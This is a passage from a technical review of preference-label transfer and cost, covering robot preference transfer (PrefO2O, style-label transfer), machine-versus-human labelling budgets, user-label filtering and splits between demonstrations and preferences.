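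PrefO2O receives no information about the new task's goal. Suppose a drawer starts half open, and one new task is to open it fully while another is to close it. The states, actions, physics and source labels are the same for both tasks, neither task has labels of its own, and the untrained agent behaves the same way in both. PrefO2O therefore receives identical inputs for the two tasks and, apart from chance, must train the same policy for both. No improvement to the encoder or the matching can change this.

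The published tests don't include such a pair. The five Meta-World target tasks were closing a drawer, pressing a button, opening a door, sweeping an object into a hole and closing a window. In tasks like these, the starting position may reveal much of the goal. If the window starts open, an arm that goes straight to it and pushes has a good chance of closing it. A learned preference for reaching and manipulating objects could produce high success rates without any information about what the user wanted.

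The matching step has an ambiguity similar to the one in the two-clip example. Swapping the two clips in every target pair reverses all the correct answers. But if the preference encoder places each swapped pair at the mirror image of the original, the distances between target pairs stay the same, so the matching and the copied labels don't change. The distances therefore can't be used to tell whether the copied labels or their opposites are right.

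In practice the votes seem to have mostly given the right direction. In one variant, the reward model started untrained and learned only from the copied labels. It began more slowly but caught up on several tasks. Presumably the pairs were spread unevenly enough to determine the direction, but a user couldn't be sure of this on a new task.

The paper states narrower limits. It assumes that the tasks belong to a related family, and it leaves open how to transfer to tasks whose preferences depend on a kind of behaviour that no source task contains. These limits don't cover the half-open drawer, which would cause trouble even if the source tasks contained many drawers.

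Neither success rates nor label accuracy can show whether preferences about how the arm moves transferred to the new task. An arm that slams a window shut still counts as successful, and label accuracy was measured with a scripted teacher that follows the written reward. To test for this transfer directly, researchers could ask people to compare successful attempts by PrefO2O with successful attempts by an agent trained on the true reward.

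### Transferring the manner of a task

Another method, from October 2026, uses demonstrations to teach the goal of a task and transfers only the style in which the robot performs it. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, studied robot policies that follow written commands. Their labels name styles, such as "grasp low" or "grasp high", without ranking them. A user who wants low grasps adds "grasp low" to the command, so nobody has to compare clips.

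Training has two stages. On the source tasks, where every demonstration has a style label, one vision-language network learns two skills:

- It carries out an instruction in the requested style.
- It recognises the style of a demonstration, answering questions such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" from three camera frames and the arm's recorded positions.

The target task comes with an instruction and 100 demonstrations that contain both styles but have no style labels. A frozen copy of the network, the recogniser, labels them. The policy then trains on these demonstrations with the labels added to the instruction.

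In simulation, the team tested five choices of style: grasp height, grasp direction, release height, distance kept from an obstacle, and where the arm places the object. The recogniser correctly labelled 96.4% of the target demonstrations on average, and at least 90% for each choice.

The trained policies followed the requested style in 83.8% of attempts. (The abstract gives 84.8%, but the five results average 83.8%.) Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations without labels reached 59.4%, not far above the 50% expected if the policy ignored the request. Both methods completed the task in nearly 90% of attempts.

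Further tests on two of the styles show where the gain comes from. The test in every row starts from the same network, which was trained on the source tasks.

| Training on the target task | Placement: task done | Placement: style followed | Grasp height: task done | Grasp height: style followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| Demonstrations without style labels | 69% | 52% | 95% | 50% |
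| Demonstrations with the recogniser's labels | 86% | 83% | 95% | 90% |
| Demonstrations with the true labels | 84% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The policy could already follow a style on the target task before any training on that task. Fine-tuning without labels destroyed this ability, probably because the policy was trained on both styles under the same instruction and learned to ignore the style phrase. Fine-tuning with the recogniser's labels preserved it. For grasp height, the recogniser made no mistakes, so the last two rows used identical labels, and the six-point gap between 90% and 96% must come from variation between training runs. The 24.4-point gain is much larger than that gap.

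On a real robot arm, the team transferred obstacle avoidance from picking up objects to pushing a bowl, and the choice between direct and rebounding shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after plain fine-tuning.

The demonstrations and the instruction define the target task, so the method avoids the missing-goal problem. Collecting the demonstrations takes the most effort, because someone must demonstrate the new task in every style that a user may request. Labelling cannot add a behaviour that the demonstrations lack. The vocabulary is fixed in advance, and most of the tests offered a single choice between two options. One test combined two choices and reached 93.8%, but all four combinations had appeared in training.

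Copying labels saves little labour on a single new task. If a person took 20 seconds to watch and label each demonstration, labelling all 100 would take about 33 minutes and cost $11 at $20 an hour. The source dataset is much larger, with 1,600 labelled demonstrations for each choice of style, although a program generated these in simulation. Hong and colleagues also trained a policy on only ten target demonstrations with true labels, which would take a person about three minutes to label. That policy followed the style 75% of the time for placement and 86% for grasp height. The recogniser would save more labour for a team that already has thousands of unlabelled demonstrations across many tasks and wants the same few commands to work on all of them.

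## Replacing human labels with cheaper ones

Pre-training and copying are both ways to get more use out of labels a team already has. They lose much of their appeal if new labels cost almost nothing. In 2026, language models could write and label 10,000 pairs of responses for $100 to $200. Having people check 400 old pairs against a new standard costs about $930 in wages, so inspecting an old dataset can cost more than replacing it.

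A labelling model also lets a team reuse the labeller instead of the labels. If the goal shifts from helpfulness to caution, many old labels become wrong, but the team can keep the same model and rewrite its instructions. Old human labels then remain useful only where the model's labels aren't good enough.

### How a language model labels a pair

Banerjee and colleagues had language models produce both the responses and the labels, in four steps:

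1. A model with 8 billion parameters, from the Tülu 3 family, receives a short description of an imaginary person and writes a message that this person might send to an assistant. It then continues the conversation for up to three turns. For summarisation, it writes a Reddit-style post instead.
2. The same model writes two responses to the last message, using different random seeds.
3. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, reads the conversation and both responses and ranks them.
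4. The larger model repeats this judgement 32 times, with the responses in random order. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the system drops ties.

The random order guards against a known weakness of language models, which can favour a response because of its position. If the order were fixed, a judge that always picked the first response would cast 32 identical votes, which could be mistaken for certainty, whereas a random order would split its votes about evenly.

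On average, 91.9% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, compared with 88.1% for summaries. As with human votes, repeating the vote averages out random errors but not a consistent bias.

The repeated votes also account for nearly all the cost. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67. A single vote would have matched the majority about 92% of the time and cut the price per pair from about 1 cent to about 0.05 cents. As with human annotators, single votes on many new pairs would probably have given more information for the same money.

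Machine labels were already far cheaper than human ones a few years earlier. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues compared training on human labels with training on an equal number of labels from a language model. They paid the $0.67 per human label quoted earlier. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 per GPT-4o label in early 2025, about a six-hundredth as much. They say their costs are in line with what Lee's team and others reported for machine-made data, after adjusting for changes in OpenAI's prices.

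### Spending the same budget on people or machines

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and machine labels at equal budgets instead of equal numbers of labels. They trained the base models Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on helpful conversation and on summarising Reddit posts. The main human datasets were HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons for summaries. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a machine-labelled pair at $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries.

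| Budget | Human pairs | Machine pairs, helpfulness | Machine pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $200 | 153 | 19,600 | 10,300 |
| $300 | 230 | 29,400 | 15,500 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The team ran each combination twice, with different samples of the data. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which a language model judge preferred the trained model's response to the reference response.

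Machine data matched or beat human data at every budget where the team tried both. Most of the improvement in helpfulness came within the first few hundred dollars. More machine data then did little for Llama and Qwen, and at $1,000 it made Olmo worse. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the machine pairs came from one small generator and one judge, so later pairs probably added little that was new.

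Training on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3 data barely changed the models' performance. With $13,000 of data, or 10,000 human-labeled pairs, Llama and Qwen outperformed every version of themselves trained on machine data, which ranged up to about 98,000 pairs. Olmo still did better with its best machine data.

On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 72% with machine data and 59% with human data. Small amounts of human data even made Qwen worse:

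| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

For summarisation, the machine pairs seem to have been more useful one for one than the human pairs, at least by this judge's standard. Most of the gain from machine data came within the first $100, which buys about 5,200 pairs, yet 10,000 human pairs did worse than the best machine data. Price alone therefore can't explain the result.

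The team also tried spending $13,000 on a mixture, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. Machine pairs are so cheap that a 5% share buys almost seven for every human helpfulness pair. Averaged over the two runs, no mixture clearly beat the better of the two pure sources. With the mixtures, Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56%, lower than with either source alone. The team didn't choose which pairs people should label, so the result doesn't rule out that a more selective split would do better.

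### Weak points in the comparison

The human price comes from red-teaming, a different kind of work in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. In 2022, Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 red-teaming samples, or about $1.30 to $1.55 each. None of the human datasets in the budget study is known to have cost this much per sample.

Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but real prices vary more than that. At $0.10 per pair, the bottom of Skywork's range, 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, and human data would produce better helpfulness results at an equal budget for two of the three models. But HelpSteer3's long responses would probably cost far more to compare. At the $2.33 in wages estimated earlier for long answers, 10,000 pairs would cost $23,300.

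The study also compares whole datasets, not just labellers. The models began by imitating the preferred responses, which in the machine data came from a Tülu model already trained as an assistant. A base model that copied those responses would probably improve even if every preference label were random. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need people and a language model to label the same pairs.

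Language models also supplied both the machine labels and the final verdicts, so the results may partly reflect preferences that the two share. The final judge was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For summaries, its instructions put format and conciseness ahead of coverage and accuracy. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on machine data. The researchers point out that the machine-trained models won even though judges usually favour longer responses. But this judge was instructed to favour concise summaries, so brevity may have helped the machine-trained models.

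To check the judge, two of the paper's authors labelled 50 comparisons for each task.

| Who agreed | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

With only 50 comparisons, each of these percentages has a margin of error of roughly 11 to 14 points. The judge agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other, but on summaries the two people agreed only slightly more often than chance. A second, larger model judged many more responses and agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summary comparisons. The summarisation results may therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge.

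### People as guides for machine labelling

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for reuse. They used a comparatively small number of human labels to help decide which pairs to trust, and machines did most of the checking.

In the first stage, people carefully verified some pairs, and language models labelled others. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. When the reward model got a pair wrong, the system found similar unverified pairs and sent them to the language models to label.

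The number of similar pairs the system fetched depended on p, the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the system fetched up to eight. Otherwise it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so four when p was 0.6 and one when p was 0.95. The language models saw similar human-verified pairs as examples before they voted. The team repeated this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

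The second stage involved no people. It filtered the remaining public pairs with two reward models, the best one from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs:

- If the best reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair needed no new judgement.
- If it disagreed, the language models judged the pair again, with human-verified examples to guide them.
- The reward model trained on human-verified pairs also had to agree with the existing label, as a further check.

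This left 26 million pairs. At the pace described earlier, Skywork's annotators produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, so each human label helped select 200 to 330 pairs. The human labour cost less than a third of a cent per pair kept, excluding computing costs.

The filtering was essential, because adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an early version of the project did not improve the team's starting reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Many of the rejected labels also seem to have been backwards, since reversing them and adding them to the training data raised the final model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6.

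In a separate test of the first cycle, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. When the language models were given similar human-verified examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with plain machine labelling. The team could not repeat this test for the whole process because each cycle depends on the one before.

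Different starting models may explain why these results seem to conflict with the budget study, where machine labels alone produced large gains. Banerjee's team trained base models with little ability as assistants, which almost any reasonable examples would improve. Skywork started from a reward model already trained on carefully chosen preferences, so its remaining mistakes were presumably on harder pairs. Cheap labels may therefore be enough to bring a weak model to an ordinary standard, while improving a good one still takes human judgement.

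### Labels from ordinary users

Chatbot users can also provide labels without being paid. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and lets the user pick one. Users know what they wanted from their question, but some click without reading, and a company can't easily check their choices.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two responses from different models, one of them better than the other. Careful users should choose the better model's response more often, while careless users should choose each about half the time. If p is the chance that a careful judge prefers model A's response, then

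P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where η measures the user's attention, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who always judges carefully.

If careful judges prefer A 74% of the time, an attentive user would pick A about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and a guesser about 25 times. Chance typically moves each count by only three or four, so the two kinds of user are fairly easy to tell apart.

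The company also needs to know how often careful judges prefer A. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if careful judges also prefer A 60% of the time, or mostly guessing, if careful judges always prefer A. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate how often careful judges prefer A.

One test of the method used 400 simulated users with 50 labels each and kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Training on only their labels gave the model a win rate over its starting version that was one to six percentage points higher than training on all the labels did. The effect of filtering also depended on the gap between the two models that wrote the responses. When the same model wrote both, filtering had no effect, because careful and careless users then choose response A equally often.

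A reward model made the simulated users' careful choices, so the experiment contained no genuine differences in taste. Some real users might consistently prefer the weaker model's plainer style. The formula would treat them as careless, and the filter would remove people whose preferences differ from the majority's. The method also requires the company to show its users some worse answers.

### Close comparisons

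Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, argue for paying people when the responses are hard to tell apart. They collected 120,000 human comparisons of answers to questions about images and videos. More than 50 annotators worked for two months, and eight experts checked their work. A question that needed a long answer took over eight minutes on average. At $20 an hour, ranking the answers to such a question would cost about $2.70 in wages, or roughly 67 cents per comparison at the dataset's average of four comparisons per question.

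The annotators could do more than choose between two answers. If all the answers were poor, they wrote a correct one. If several were equally good, they added an error to one of them to make a usable pair. They also caught faulty questions. For example, one geometry problem did not give enough information to work out the length of a side. GPT-4o gave its top ranking to a model that had calculated an answer anyway, while the human annotator pointed out that the problem could not be solved.

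Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o did much worse than human experts at comparing responses. They tested it on 170 pairs from their own dataset, so the human annotators' rankings were correct by definition. A reward model trained on their data also beat GPT-4o on these pairs, but it had learned from the same annotators.

Newer evidence weakens the case for human labelers on questions with a definite answer. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI tested several models on JudgeBench, a set of difficult text comparisons. GPT-4o chose correctly 59.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later model that reasons before answering, scored 86.2% at its highest setting. It was right on every coding pair but on only 67.5% of the pairs that tested knowledge.

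JudgeBench does not test taste or image interpretation, so people may still do better at those. But when two careful readers agree on only 60% of summaries, as in the budget study, one reader's labels are not a reliable standard either. The strongest remaining reasons to ask people are that they can notice a faulty question and say what they personally want.

### Machine labels for robots

A vision-language model can compare images of a robot's behaviour in much the same way. Someone can also specify the goal in words, which avoids the problem of the half-open drawer.

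The accuracy of these labels is less certain. Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F, which used GPT-4o to label a robot's behaviour from images. Its labels matched those of a scripted teacher less often than PrefO2O's did. Wang's team suspects that the labels reflected whether a scene looked plausible and missed details that mattered to the task. Images also give little information about force or smoothness. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

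Cheap labels save less money here than they do for text. Even a free labeller saves little when a person can label enough short clips for a task in about an hour. Its main advantage is that training never has to wait for a person to provide labels.

### Demonstrations or preferences

A team with a fixed budget also has to decide how to split it between preference labels and demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. Raghavendra and colleagues tested budgets of up to 20,000 examples, varying the share of demonstrations from none to all, on four tasks: summarising, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

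Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With larger datasets, models generally did better when a larger share of the examples were preference labels. On three of the tasks, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, but the desired answers included the working. Preference training penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which made this style hard to learn. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first was enough to teach the format and improved results on analytical tests such as school mathematics by 15% to 20%.

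The best split also depends on the prices of demonstrations and preference labels. A GPT-4o demonstration cost the team $0.0023, about twice as much as a preference label. The human prices given earlier are closer together. The team also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the money on demonstrations was best only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than preference labels.

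The table shows the cost of the two sets of examples that performed about equally well, assuming $0.75 per human demonstration and $0.67 per human label.

| Source of the examples | 5,000 examples, a quarter demonstrations | 20,000 examples, three quarters demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| People | $3,450 | $14,600 |
| GPT-4o | $7 | $40 |

Choosing the better split saves more than $11,000 with human data but only $33 with GPT-4o, so a team using GPT-4o can afford to try several splits and keep the one that works best.
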